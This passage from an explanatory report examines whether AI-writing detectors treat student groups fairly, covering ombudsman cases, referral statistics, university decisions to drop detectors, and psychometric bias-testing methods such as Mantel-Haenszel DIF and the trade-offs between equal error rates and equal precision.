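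The autistic student had given the university details of their planning and notes, but could not attend the disciplinary panel because of anxiety, depression and a recent bereavement. The panel compared the essay with other work by the student, decided that AI had written parts of it and gave it zero. The student pointed out that the same software had flagged an earlier essay, which the university had accepted as the student's own.

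The Office of the Independent Adjudicator upheld the complaint. It accepted that the panel had engaged with the essay and had not relied only on the detector. But it found that the panel had not properly considered the student's evidence, had not shared some of the comparison essays and had not given sufficient reasons. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. The repeated flags suggest that something about this student's style triggers the detector, though one case can't show whether autism is the cause.

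In the Grammarly case, the university held an oral exam long after the student had submitted the work, and showed the student none of its evidence beforehand. The examiners asked about the subject but not about how the student had written the assignment. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator concluded that the exam alone could not show whether the student had committed misconduct. The student had believed that Grammarly was allowed because English was not their first language, and the university never explained why it dismissed this point.

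The evidence in the postgraduate's case was stronger, since references to works that don't exist are a well-known sign of AI use. The student blamed poor record-keeping and produced the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator was concerned that the university hadn't explained why it found this unpersuasive, and the university agreed to reconsider.

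In the case the university won, a student admitted in an oral exam that they had used AI to help write a dissertation, which they had not declared on the submission form. The university gave a mark of zero. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator found this reasonable because the university had also considered draft notes and the student's responses, and its policy clearly required students to acknowledge AI use. The case summary does not mention a detector score.

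In the sixth case, an MBA student used a detector to argue that AI had partly written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the Office of the Independent Adjudicator rejected the complaint.

These cases don't show how often universities get such decisions wrong. The ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, published them as lessons and says in its *Casework note* that it receives few complaints about AI. Students with light penalties may not bother to complain. In the same note, the ombudsman places the burden of proof on the university and asks it to consider whether assumptions about AI use could be biased against the writing style of disabled students or non-native writers.

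### Referrals by student background

The most detailed British figures on who faces misconduct proceedings predate ChatGPT. They come from *Academic integrity or academic misconduct?* (2024), which used freedom-of-information requests to universities about the last semester of 2020/21. Only 16 institutions supplied usable data on students' backgrounds.

Students who had taken an English-language assessment before enrolling made up a larger share of universities' referrals than of the student population. So did Chinese, Indian, Nigerian and Greek nationals, while British, American, French and German nationals made up a smaller share. Students in several disability categories, including the one that covers autism, were referred less often than expected. The researchers suggest that support services may help these students, or that markers may be lenient when they see a note about a disability,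 which a detector score does not take into account.

The researchers found no significant differences between groups in the share of referred students whose cases universities upheld. For nationality, that result depends on the strict significance threshold of 0.006 that they used to allow for multiple tests. The published test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.02, which would be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison by English-language assessment covered only 250 students.

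The process could be unfair even if universities upheld the same share of cases in every group. Suppose a university refers 10 of every 1,000 students in one group and 20 of every 1,000 in another, and half of the referrals in each group are mistaken. Even if it dismisses every mistaken case, it investigates 5 innocent students per 1,000 in the first group and 10 per 1,000 in the second. If it dismisses only some of the mistaken cases, at the same rate in both groups, it also wrongly punishes twice as many students per 1,000 in the second group.

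The same paper cites a study by Robey and colleagues (2022) of a university in the southwestern United States. White students and American citizens there were more likely to face misconduct proceedings, but non-citizens and students from underrepresented racial groups received harsher sanctions for the same level of misconduct.

### The survey of accused teenagers

Black teenagers in the United States are more likely than their peers to report being falsely accused of using AI. For *The Dawn of the AI Era*, a report for the nonprofit Common Sense Media, Madden, Calvin and colleagues (2024) asked teenagers whether a teacher had ever flagged their work as AI-generated when it wasn't. Among 771 respondents whose teachers had a position on AI use, 20% of Black teenagers said yes, compared with 10% of Latino and 7% of White teenagers. The gap between Black and White teenagers is too large to be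 due to chance in sampling. The Latino figure is less certain because 23% of Latino teenagers weren't sure.

Madden and colleagues suggest that detection software and the way teachers use it may be worsening existing racial disparities in school discipline. The survey can't show how much of the gap comes from the software. Of the teenagers who reported a flag, 27% said nobody had run their work through a detector, so teachers' suspicions must have played a part. And in the audit by Stowe and colleagues, most detectors were less likely to flag Black students' essays.

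Differences in AI use could also contribute. Among teenagers who used generative AI, 59% of Black respondents had used it for homework help, compared with 47% of White respondents. Word In Black's *Black teens lead in AI use for schoolwork, Pew survey shows* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a later survey by the Pew Research Center (2026). Some students who used AI may deny it, and others may consider a flag false because they had permission to use AI. Black teenagers were about twice as likely as White or Latino teenagers to report that a teacher had asked them to use AI for help with writing.

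Neither the survey nor the referral study measures a detector's false positive rate. The survey counts people who report at least one flag, and that count depends on how much of their work teachers scanned. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written papers in every group, independently each time. A student with seven scanned papers has a 6.8% chance of at least one false flag, and a student with 22 has a 19.8% chance. A difference in the number of papers scanned could therefore be enough to produce a gap as large as the one between White and Black teenagers.

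The referral study covers a period before universities used AI detectors, so it has no detector results, but it provides a baseline. If a university now refers more international students than domestic ones for suspected AI use, the detector may not be the only cause, because a similar gap already existed.

A new two-year study may help separate the causes of the gap in the survey. Hashemzadeh reports in *Why are Black students more likely to be falsely accused* that Taylor McGee of Christopher Newport University will study how teachers in Virginia and Los Angeles identify AI-generated work. McGee plans to examine bias in both the teachers and the detectors they use.

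### Switching detectors off or keeping them

Universities in several countries have stopped using AI detectors, for different reasons.

| University | Detector off since | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, United States | August 2023 | Risk of false flags |
| Australian Catholic University | March 2025 | Ineffective |
| Waterloo, Canada | September 2025 | Unreliable, risk of wrongful accusations |
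| Stellenbosch, South Africa | End of 2025 | Creates an illusion of control |
| Washington State, United States | February 2026 | False flags, distress among students |

Aformeziem also lists Curtin University in Australia and the University of California's Los Angeles and San Diego campuses. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reports that the University of Cape Town and the University of the Free State have also switched detection off. *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that Newcastle and Westminster, like Southampton before them, won't renew their Turnitin contracts at all.

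Group bias is rarely the main reason. Washington State mentions higher error rates for neurodivergent students and non-native writers, but only as part of a general concern about false flags. That concern weakens as detectors improve, but Davis's other objections don't depend on the error rate. For example, students can't see Turnitin's AI report before their instructor does, so they can't raise a problem first.

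The University of Melbourne has kept Turnitin's detector to select work for closer review, but staff must have additional evidence before they report a student. *The Algorithm on Trial*, an investigation by the university's student newspaper, *Farrago*, describes one student who waited four months for an allegation based on inconsistent referencing and an AI score above 50%. The hearing lasted about five minutes, and the university dropped the case a week later. The investigation also cites an anonymous tutor who said that markers are paid for 30 minutes per essay, while a proper check for AI takes about two hours. The tutor believes the detector tends to flag non-native writers who learned to build sentences in a highly structured way. The student union's advocacy service still considers the tool too unreliable to prompt an allegation by itself, but says that staff training and policy changes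 in 2025 improved matters.

Some instructors make a similar case for keeping detection. Mills writes in *A brief update* that she still uses it in her writing classes, along with a close look at each student's writing process and sometimes a meeting before she assigns a grade.

Detector flags can also be correct. Palmer (2026), in *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?*, reports that Dartmouth College's provost resigned in October 2026 after a detector flagged some of his published writing and he admitted using a language model to help him write. Pangram scored a Berkeley mathematics professor's opinion piece as 33% AI-generated, and she said she had used AI only for editing. Her case raises the same difficulty as the polished abstracts that Karr and colleagues tested.

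A university that gives up detection needs another way to protect its assessments. Students can use AI to complete many unsupervised tasks to a high standard with little engagement of their own, according to research published in November 2026 by England's higher education regulator and the charity Advance HE (reported in Goldbach, 2026, *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*). Melbourne is moving towards oral exams and supervised tasks. The South African universities that dropped detection favor similar methods, but these take more staff time.

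Until assessments change, instructors without a detector must rely on their own judgment. Davis warns that even people who use AI often and are good at spotting it can wrongly flag 4% or more of human texts, a higher rate than Turnitin claims for its software. Hardly anyone has measured whether these errors affect some groups of students more than others.

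## How do test designers decide whether a test is unfair to a group?

Test designers start with how someone plans to use a score. They then compare people from different groups who are alike on what the test measures, and treat any remaining difference in results as a warning of bias. A gap between two groups' overall results doesn't by itself show that a test is unfair, because the groups may differ in what the test measures. These methods come from psychometrics, the science of mental and educational measurement. Many of them also work for AI-content detectors, but test designers match people on ability, and it is less obvious what an auditor should match essays on.

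### Validity and the use of a score

The main American reference on testing is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. It defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. On this definition, no test is valid in itself. Evidence that a mathematics test is good for placing students in next year's course doesn't show that it is valid for judging their teachers.

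In one example, a school district tests children's readiness for kindergarten and screens out those with low scores. If high scorers do better at kindergarten tasks, the score is a valid measure of readiness. But if the district also claims that its policy benefits children the most, it needs separate evidence, because the low scorers might gain more from attending.

In the same way, a detector score could justify a talk with a student but be too weak to justify a penalty. To penalize a student, a university needs evidence that the detector separates human from AI text, that it does so for this kind of assignment and writer, and that the AI use it detects broke the rules. A vendor's low average error rate supports only the first of these claims, and AERA, APA and NCME stress that strong evidence for one part of such an argument doesn't reduce the need for evidence for the others.

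A test's developer must supply evidence to support the uses it intends, and anyone who uses the test differently must supply evidence to support that use. If a vendor recommends treating its score only as a reason to look more closely, a university that treats the score as proof must show that this is justified.

In psychometrics, a test's construct is the quantity it is meant to measure. A score can miss part of the construct, or it can vary because of something else, which psychometricians call construct-irrelevant variance. A mathematics test with wordy questions partly measures reading, which puts students who are still learning English at a disadvantage. A detector's construct is whether AI produced the text. Plain vocabulary, formality and length are irrelevant to that construct, but they can affect the score.

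*Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups* (Rodriguez and Thurlow, 2025) summarizes the four views of fairness in the *Standards*: equitable treatment during testing, access to what the test measures, absence of measurement bias, and valid interpretation of each person's score. The statistical methods below mostly address measurement bias. Several of the misconduct cases instead involved inequitable treatment, such as a university withholding evidence from the student, which a more accurate detector wouldn't have fixed.

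### Impact and differential item functioning

Test designers call a difference in results between groups "impact", whatever its cause. Differential item functioning, or DIF, is a difference on an item, usually a single question, that remains among people who are alike on what the test measures. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, explain the distinction as the need to "compare the comparable".

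Suppose that 80% of strong students and 40% of weak students answer a question correctly, whichever group they belong to. Half of the first group and a quarter of the second are strong students. Then 60% of the first group and 50% of the second answer correctly, which is an impact of 10 percentage points with no DIF.

Impact, meaning a score gap between groups, doesn't by itself show that a test is biased, though public arguments about testing often treat it as proof. In 2019, a letter asked the University of California to stop using admissions tests and cited large score gaps by race and income. NCME's *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019) replied that such gaps aren't enough to show bias. Differences in raw flag rates aren't enough to show that a detector is biased, either. In the admissions study by Isley and colleagues, GPTZero flagged far more international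 than domestic applicants, mostly because more of the international applicants had used AI.

A test that measures accurately can still be a bad choice. Rodriguez and Thurlow imagine a diagnostic reading test that picks out 80% to 90% of students of color for remedial teaching but only 10% of White students. They would reject that use of the test regardless of its technical quality. This is compatible with NCME's position, which concerns whether a measurement is biased rather than whether a school should act on it. Their conclusion is debatable, because if the reading difficulties were real, dropping the test could leave those children without help.

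Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for bias in a question. If one group has studied more geometry, the geometry questions on a mathematics test will probably show DIF, yet geometry may well belong on the test. Someone has to find the cause of the difference and judge whether that cause is relevant to what the test is meant to measure.

### The Mantel-Haenszel method

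The best-known way to look for DIF began in medical statistics. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied it to test questions at the testing company ETS. The method compares a reference group with a focal group, which is the group that might be at a disadvantage. It has three steps:

1. Sort people into levels on a matching variable, usually their total test score.
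2. At each level, count how many people in each group got the question right and how many got it wrong.
3. Combine the counts from all levels into a single odds ratio.

For a detector, essays take the place of people, and "flagged" and "not flagged" take the place of right and wrong answers. At level *k*, let *F* and *f* be the numbers of focal-group essays that the detector flagged and didn't flag. Let *R* and *r* be the same numbers for the reference group, and *N* the total number of essays at that level. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is

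α = Σ (*F*ₖ · *r*ₖ / *N*ₖ) / Σ (*R*ₖ · *f*ₖ / *N*ₖ)

A value of 1 means that, after matching, the odds of a flag are the same for both groups overall. A value of 2 means the focal group's odds are twice as high.

ETS converts this ratio to its own scale of question difficulty with the formula

MH D-DIF = −2.35 · ln(α)

and sorts questions into three classes by the size of the result, ignoring its sign. ETS puts the reference group's odds on top of the ratio, but swapping the groups changes only the sign.

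| ETS class | Size of MH D-DIF | Equivalent odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A (negligible) | Below 1, or not significantly different from 0 | Below 1.53, or not significantly different from 1 |
| B (moderate) | Everything between A and C | Usually 1.53 to 1.89 |
| C (large) | At least 1.5, and significantly above 1 | At least 1.89, and significantly above 1.53 |

Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule for class C often misses DIF even in large samples. One reason is that if a question's true value is exactly 1.5, random error puts the estimate below 1.5 about half the time. The rule therefore misses the question at least half the time, however many people take the test.

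The method also produces false alarms. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing organization ACT, reports simulations in which the procedure raised no more of them than expected. But when it flags only about 5% of questions, many of those flags could be due to chance. A company that tests 200 fair questions at the 5% level should expect about ten false alarms. As with an AI detector, a higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more of the questions that really show DIF.

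### A worked example with human essays

Suppose a university audits a detector on 2,000 essays known to be written by people, 1,000 from each of two groups. One group, the focal group, tends to write shorter essays.

| | Reference group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Short essays | 200 | 800 |
| Short essays wrongly flagged | 20 (10%) | 120 (15%) |
| Long essays | 800 | 200 |
| Long essays wrongly flagged | 16 (2%) | 6 (3%) |
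| All essays wrongly flagged | 36 (3.6%) | 126 (12.6%) |

Overall, the detector wrongly flags the other group 3.5 times as often. Among essays of similar length, it flags that group only 1.5 times as often. With length as the matching variable, the odds ratio is

α = (120 · 180/1,000 + 6 · 784/1,000) / (20 · 680/1,000 + 16 · 194/1,000) = 26.304 / 16.704 ≈ 1.57

compared with 3.86 without matching. On the ETS scale, the matched result has a size of about 1.07, which is class B if it is statistically significant. The unmatched result has a size of about 3.2, far into class C.

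The matched result is significant only if the Mantel-Haenszel test is run without the usual continuity correction. The p-value is 0.056 with the correction, which puts the detector in class A, and 0.044 without it, which puts the detector in class B. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.01 to 2.46, so the true difference could be almost nothing or large enough for class C. If the university audited twice as many essays and found the same rates, the result would clearly be class B.

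Dorans and Holland describe a second method, called standardization, which gives the difference in percentage points. Unlike an odds ratio, that difference shows a university how many more students will face a false flag. The method is to calculate what the reference group's rate would be if its essays had the same mix of lengths as the other group's, which is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%, or 8.4%. The other group's actual rate is 12.6%, so 4.2 points of the original 9-point gap remain after matching. The difference in length accounts for the other 4.8.

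That split depends on which group's essay lengths the comparison uses. If both groups wrote mostly long essays, as the reference group does, their rates would be 3.6% and 5.4%, a gap of only 1.8 points. Anyone who reports that length explains most of the gap should therefore state whose essay lengths they used.

### What an audit may match on

In the example, matching on length reduces the measured gap, but an honest student in the other group still has a 12.6% chance of a false flag. The detector wrongly flags 90 more essays per thousand from that group than from the reference group. Length explains about 48 of those 90, but the students who wrote them are still wrongly flagged.

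To check for differential item functioning (DIF), test designers compare people who are matched on what the test is meant to measure. A detector is meant to measure whether AI produced the text, and people wrote every essay in this audit. The two groups are therefore already matched, whatever the length of their essays, and the detector should treat them alike. Matching the essays on length doesn't excuse any of the 9-point gap.

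The usual defense of a test with unequal results is that the groups really do differ in what it measures, such as knowledge of mathematics. The vendor of a detector can't use this defense when the detector wrongly flags one group's essays more often, because humans wrote all of the essays being compared.

Matching groups on the wrong variable can hide a test's unfairness. The *Standards* describes an employment test that requires sophisticated reading for a job that requires only minimal literacy. If an auditor compared applicants with the same reading ability, the gap between groups could disappear. The *Standards* would still reject the claim that the score predicts performance equally well for all groups, because the test measures a skill that the job doesn't need. Matching essays on perplexity to audit a perplexity detector is a similar mistake. If the detector's score is only perplexity,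 the matched gap must be zero, even if the detector flags every non-native writer.

Matching on length or predictability still helps find the cause of a gap. The regressions by Stowe and colleagues, which held perplexity and length constant, are best read as a search for causes. If length explains most of the gap, the vendor could set a stricter threshold for short essays or refuse to score them.

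If the detector in the example refused to score short essays, it would falsely flag 16 of the reference group's 1,000 essays and only 6 of the other group's. It would also score 80% of the reference group's essays but only 20% of the other group's, which would make AI use easier to hide in the other group.

A stricter threshold for short essays avoids this. If it lowered the reference group's rate on short essays to 2% and left the odds ratio unchanged, the other group's rate would be about 3.1%. The overall gap would shrink from 9 points to about 1, but the detector would miss more short AI-written essays.

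Even an audit of the burden on honest writers sometimes has to compare essays of similar length. Liang and colleagues compared TOEFL essays with eighth-graders' essays on different tasks. If one set was shorter only because of how the researchers collected it, the comparison would exaggerate or hide the gap in error rates that the two groups would face in the same classroom, so the auditor should remove the difference in length. But if one group hands in shorter essays in the courses where the university uses the detector, the difference is part of what those students face, and the main result should include it.

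Test designers cannot observe ability directly, so they usually match people by total score on the test they are checking. This is partly circular. If every question is harder for one group to the same degree, that group's total scores fall too. People with equal totals then look equally able, and the analysis does not detect the problem.

One partial remedy is refinement, in which analysts remove suspicious questions from the total score and repeat the comparison. Zwick found that refinement helps when most of the DIF favors the same group, but can make detection worse when some questions favor one group and some the other. She recommends refinement when the pattern is unknown.

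Testing a detector by matching essays on its own score would be circular, because essays with the same score are treated the same and the gap between groups would always be zero. Matching on another detector's score is little better if the two make the same mistakes, as detectors in 2023 often did.

### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance is the general principle behind DIF analysis. William Meredith and Roger Millsap, two psychometricians, developed much of its theory. A score *X* has measurement invariance if

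P(*X* | *T*, *G*) = P(*X* | *T*)

where *T* is the true value of what the test measures and *G* is the person's group. Once we know the true value, knowing the group tells us nothing more about the likely score.

For tests with several questions, researchers often assume that the score on question *j* follows a straight line:

*X*ⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼ · *T* + εⱼ

They then check the parts of this model in order. First, the same questions should measure the same construct in each group. Next, the slopes λⱼ should be equal, so that an increase in ability raises the score by the same amount in each group. The intercepts τⱼ should also be equal, or one group gains the same advantage at every level of ability. The strictest version, which Meredith called strict factorial invariance, also requires the random part εⱼ to have the same variance in each group.

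The true value that a detector estimates is either human or AI, so invariance has two parts. Human texts must have the same distribution of scores in every group, and so must AI texts. If both hold, the groups have equal false positive rates and equal detection rates at every threshold. An audit at a single threshold is a weaker test, because two groups can have equal rates at 0.5 and unequal rates at 0.9.

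Comparing average scores is an even weaker test. Suppose the scores of two groups' human-written texts follow bell curves with the same average, but the second group's scores spread 20% more widely, perhaps because its texts are shorter. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the first group's texts would wrongly flag 2.6% of the second group's. An audit that compared only averages, as Stowe and colleagues did in part of their study, would miss this difference.

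The Mantel-Haenszel method doesn't test invariance exactly. Analysts usually consider a question free of DIF if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly in every group, according to *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?* (Zwick, 1989). Holland and Thayer had shown that this definition agrees with the Mantel-Haenszel one under the Rasch model, in which that chance depends only on the difference between a person's ability and the question's difficulty. Under more general models, the two definitions can disagree when the groups differ in average ability. The method can then report DIF in a question that treats equally able people the same, because it matches people by total score, which measures ability imperfectly.

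An audit of human-written essays avoids this problem, because it knows the true value for every essay.

### Cleary's rule for biased prediction

In the 1960s, T. Anne Cleary, a researcher at ETS, assessed fairness by comparing outcomes for people from different groups who had the same test score. Invariance instead compares the scores of people with the same true level of what the test measures. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces Cleary's work to the debate about testing that followed the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

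Under Cleary's rule, a test is biased with respect to a group if a single regression line fitted to everyone gives predictions that are consistently too high or too low for that group. She compared SAT scores with the college grades of Black and White students at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to earn. Many critics argue that the SAT is biased against Black students, which would seem to imply the opposite result. As one explanation, Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that college grades may be even more biased than the test.

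Random error in the scores offers another explanation. Suppose two groups' average abilities are 100 and 90, and the test measures ability without bias but with some noise. If 80% of the variation in scores within each group reflects real ability, the best estimate for someone with score *X* is

0.8 · *X* + 0.2 · (group average)

Two people from different groups with the same score then have expected abilities 2 points apart, because their groups' averages differ by 10. A common regression line would predict too high a result for the group with the lower average, so the test fails Cleary's rule even though it has measurement invariance. AERA, APA and NCME warn that differences in prediction can arise from measurement error and don't necessarily mean that scores have different meanings.

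Robert Thorndike, another psychometrician, objected in 1971 that this kind of analysis assumes that the outcome is itself a relevant, reliable and unbiased measure. Applying Cleary's rule to a detector would mean checking whether essays with the same AI score are equally likely to be AI-written in every group. Thorndike's objection is serious here because universities rarely learn for certain who wrote an essay, whereas they eventually learn their students' grades.

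The results of misconduct hearings are a poor substitute, because the detector's score influences them. In the 10,000-essay example from the first section, flags on non-native writers' essays were right less often (64%) than flags on native writers' essays (90%). If a panel trusted the detector and upheld 90% of flags in both groups, the university's records would not show that difference.

Hutchinson and Mitchell also describe a disagreement about what fairness applies to. Cleary treated bias as a property of the test, while Thorndike thought fairness depended on how people use it. He argued that an institution could use different regression lines and thresholds for different groups. In 1981, the United States Employment Service began a similar practice, ranking applicants by percentile within their own ethnic group. Congress banned this in 1991.

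Work on mathematical definitions of fairness largely stopped after 1976, partly because the definitions conflicted with one another. In 2001, Nancy Cole, who had proposed one of the definitions, and Michael Zieky wrote that three decades of research had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair. Hutchinson and Mitchell conclude that machine-learning researchers should state the values behind their definitions and study the causes of unfairness. DIF analysis remained in use, probably because test designers could act on its results by examining the questions it flagged and perhaps removing them.

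### One score instead of many questions

A detector has no similar list. Hutchinson and Mitchell compare a test's questions to a machine-learning model's input features, and say they know of no equivalent of DIF analysis for features. They suggest taking cases with the same model score and comparing how a feature is distributed in different groups. For example, an auditor could take essays with an AI score of 0.9 and check whether learners' essays contain more short sentences than native writers' essays. A difference might suggest a cause, but it can't show that sentence length produced the score.

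A test designer can drop one question out of 40 and leave the rest of the test almost unchanged. A trained classifier may have no separate part that the vendor can remove, so even if the auditor finds the cause of the unequal error rates, the vendor usually has to retrain the whole detector, as Pangram does, and then audit it again.

The conventional limits for DIF also suit a test of many questions better than a detector. With the standardization method, test designers usually treat a difference of less than 5 percentage points as negligible. On a 40-question test, a question with a difference that small lowers a group's average score by less than 0.05 points. The same difference in a detector's false positive rate could mean up to 50 more wrongly flagged essays per thousand. The 4.2-point gap that remained in the worked example would be negligible by this convention.

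The ETS classes can also be too lenient. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of one group's essays and 1.5% of another's, the odds ratio is about 1.5, which is class A. Yet the second group would receive 50% more false flags per essay. A university should look at both the ratio and the number of extra false flags, and set limits that reflect the harm of an accusation.

Audits also need larger samples when error rates are low. Zwick thought ETS could probably relax its minimum sample sizes if it improved its rules for flagging questions. But a good detector produces very few false flags, whereas most test questions produce plenty of both right and wrong answers. An audit needs about 2,300 human-written essays from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 1% and 2%.

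The detector's auditor has one important advantage in knowing that a person wrote the essays that were supervised or that predate AI text generators. That advantage is limited to the audit, because a university doesn't know for certain who wrote ordinary coursework and so can't use it to calculate the detector's false positive rate.

### Fairness checks for automated essay scoring

Automated essay scoring is the closest precedent in testing for an AI detector. Software gives a whole essay one score, and there are often no individual questions to analyze. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) describes the checks that ETS used before relying on such software.

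Their framework compares the software with trained human raters:

- The correlation between human and machine scores should be at least 0.70, and so should a measure of agreement called quadratic weighted kappa.
- Agreement between the software and a human should be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans.
- The average machine score should differ from the average human score by no more than 0.15 standard deviations overall.
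- Within each group of test takers, that difference should be no more than 0.10 standard deviations.

The limit is stricter for groups because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall average. If the software scored one group 0.2 standard deviations too high and an equally large group 0.2 too low, the overall difference would be zero, but both groups would fail the check. Test designers using the framework also check whether human and machine scores relate similarly to other measures, such as scores on other parts of the test.

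If human raters undervalue one group's writing and the software copies them, the software will still pass a comparison with those raters. An audit of a detector avoids this problem as long as it uses essays whose origin is certain instead of people's guesses about who wrote them.

The limit of 0.10 standard deviations would be too loose for a detector, because a detector flags only extreme scores. If scores follow a bell curve and the threshold wrongly flags 1% of one group's essays, it would wrongly flag about 1.3% of the essays from a group that scores 0.10 standard deviations higher, a rate about 30% greater. An auditor should therefore compare false positive rates at the threshold the university will use.

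The test-design practice that carries over best to AI-content detectors is checking how the software performs for each group before using it. This requires access that vendors may not want to give. NCME's *Testing Standards*, an overview of the 2014 edition, describes a conflict in automated essay scoring between protecting proprietary algorithms and letting users evaluate them. A detector's vendor could resolve much of this conflict by letting auditors submit essays and see the scores. Auditors could then measure error rates for each group without seeing the algorithm, though they could not always explain those rates.

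The *Standards* may soon deal with AI more directly. In June 2024, the three organizations named a committee to revise them, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, reports that respondents wanted the new edition to address AI, machine learning and automation. Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* recommends that the new edition also make developers responsible for a transparent fairness argument, which explains, with evidence, how they know a test is fair to everyone who takes it.

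## Which kinds of equal treatment can one classifier deliver at once?

If one group uses AI more than another, a detector that sometimes flags human work can't give both groups equal false positive rates, equal detection rates and equal precision at once. A university has to decide which of the three may differ. The choice matters little for the best current detectors on ordinary prose, because they make so few errors, but it matters much more for weaker detectors, short texts and drafts that students have polished with AI.

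### Three demands and one equation

Each kind of equal treatment protects different people. Equal false positive rates give honest writers in both groups the same risk of being flagged. Equal detection rates give people who used AI the same risk of being caught. Equal precision lets an instructor trust a flag equally in both groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls the combination of equal false positive rates and equal detection rates "equalized odds".

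Suppose AI wrote a share *p* of a group's essays, and the detector has a detection rate *D* and a false positive rate *F*. It rightly flags a share *pD* of the group's essays and wrongly flags a share (1 − *p*)*F*. Its precision *V* is therefore

*V* = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

and solving for *F* gives

*F* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] · [(1 − *V*)/*V*] · *D*

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this equation to study tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If a detector has the same precision and detection rate for two groups, its false positive rates for them must differ in proportion to *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds that an essay from each group is AI-written.

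In this example, AI wrote 10% of the essays in one group and 30% in another. If a detector has 90% precision and an 80% detection rate in both groups, its false positive rate must be (1/9) · (1/9) · 0.8, or 1.0%, in the low-use group and (3/7) · (1/9) · 0.8, or 3.8%, in the high-use group. The table keeps the low-use group's results fixed and shows how each choice affects the high-use group.

| Kept equal across the groups | False positive rate, high-use group | Detection rate, high-use group | Precision, high-use group |
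|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and precision | 3.8% | 80% | 90% |
| False positives and detection | 1.0% | 80% | 97% |
| False positives and precision | 1.0% | 21% | 90% |

Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. The news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those rates, a score whose high-risk ratings are equally likely to be right for both groups, and which detects the same share of reoffenders in each, must have a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also detected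 a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones, which pushed the ratio higher.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated in each group, so that among essays with a score of 0.7, for example, AI wrote 70%.
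- Human-written essays have the same average score in both groups.
- AI-written essays have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let *x* be the average score of human essays and *y* the average score of AI essays. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

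*p* = *p* · *y* + (1 − *p*) · *x*, which means that *x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] · (1 − *y*)

When two groups have different base rates but the same *x* and *y*, the equation can hold for both only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score that nearly meets all three conditions must be close to one of the two exceptions.

Detectors can come close to perfect prediction. A detector that wrongly flags 0.01% of human essays and catches 99% of AI essays in both groups would have a precision of 99.91% in the low-use group and 99.98% in the high-use group, a difference too small to notice. Equal base rates are less likely. In the admissions data that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero flagged 69.3% of international and 38.6% of domestic applicants, mostly because their actual AI use differed. If those were the true base rates, the odds of AI authorship would be 2.26 and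 0.63, so giving both groups equal precision and equal detection rates would require a false positive rate about 3.6 times as high for international applicants as for domestic ones.

### The same conflict in testing

Psychometricians had earlier found a similar conflict between measurement invariance and Cleary's rule for unbiased prediction. Roger Millsap showed in 1997 that, apart from some unusual cases, a test can't satisfy both if the groups differ in ability. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, argue that psychologists should prefer measurement invariance in such cases. Otherwise they would have to call a test unbiased even though equally able people from different groups could expect different scores. The detector with false positive rates of 1.0% and 3.8% has the same defect, because honest writers face different risks of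 being falsely flagged depending on their group.

Borsboom and colleagues also point out that even a test that treats equally able people identically will usually have different error rates in groups with different average ability. Unqualified people just below the pass mark are the most likely to pass by mistake, and a group with a higher average has a larger share of its unqualified members there. Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, corrected some of the original inequalities and showed that this result doesn't depend on bell-shaped distributions.

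This second conflict disappears if every essay is either human-written or AI-written, because all human-written essays then have the same true value. It returns if AI use is a matter of degree. Suppose a university allows AI polishing, and a detector flags 1% of unaided essays and 20% of polished ones, regardless of the student's group. If 10% of rule-abiding students in one group and 40% in another polish their essays, the groups' false positive rates are 2.9% and 8.6%. The detector treats the same kind of essay identically in both groups, yet rule-abiding students in the second group are about three times as likely to be falsely flagged.

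### Garland's three bounds

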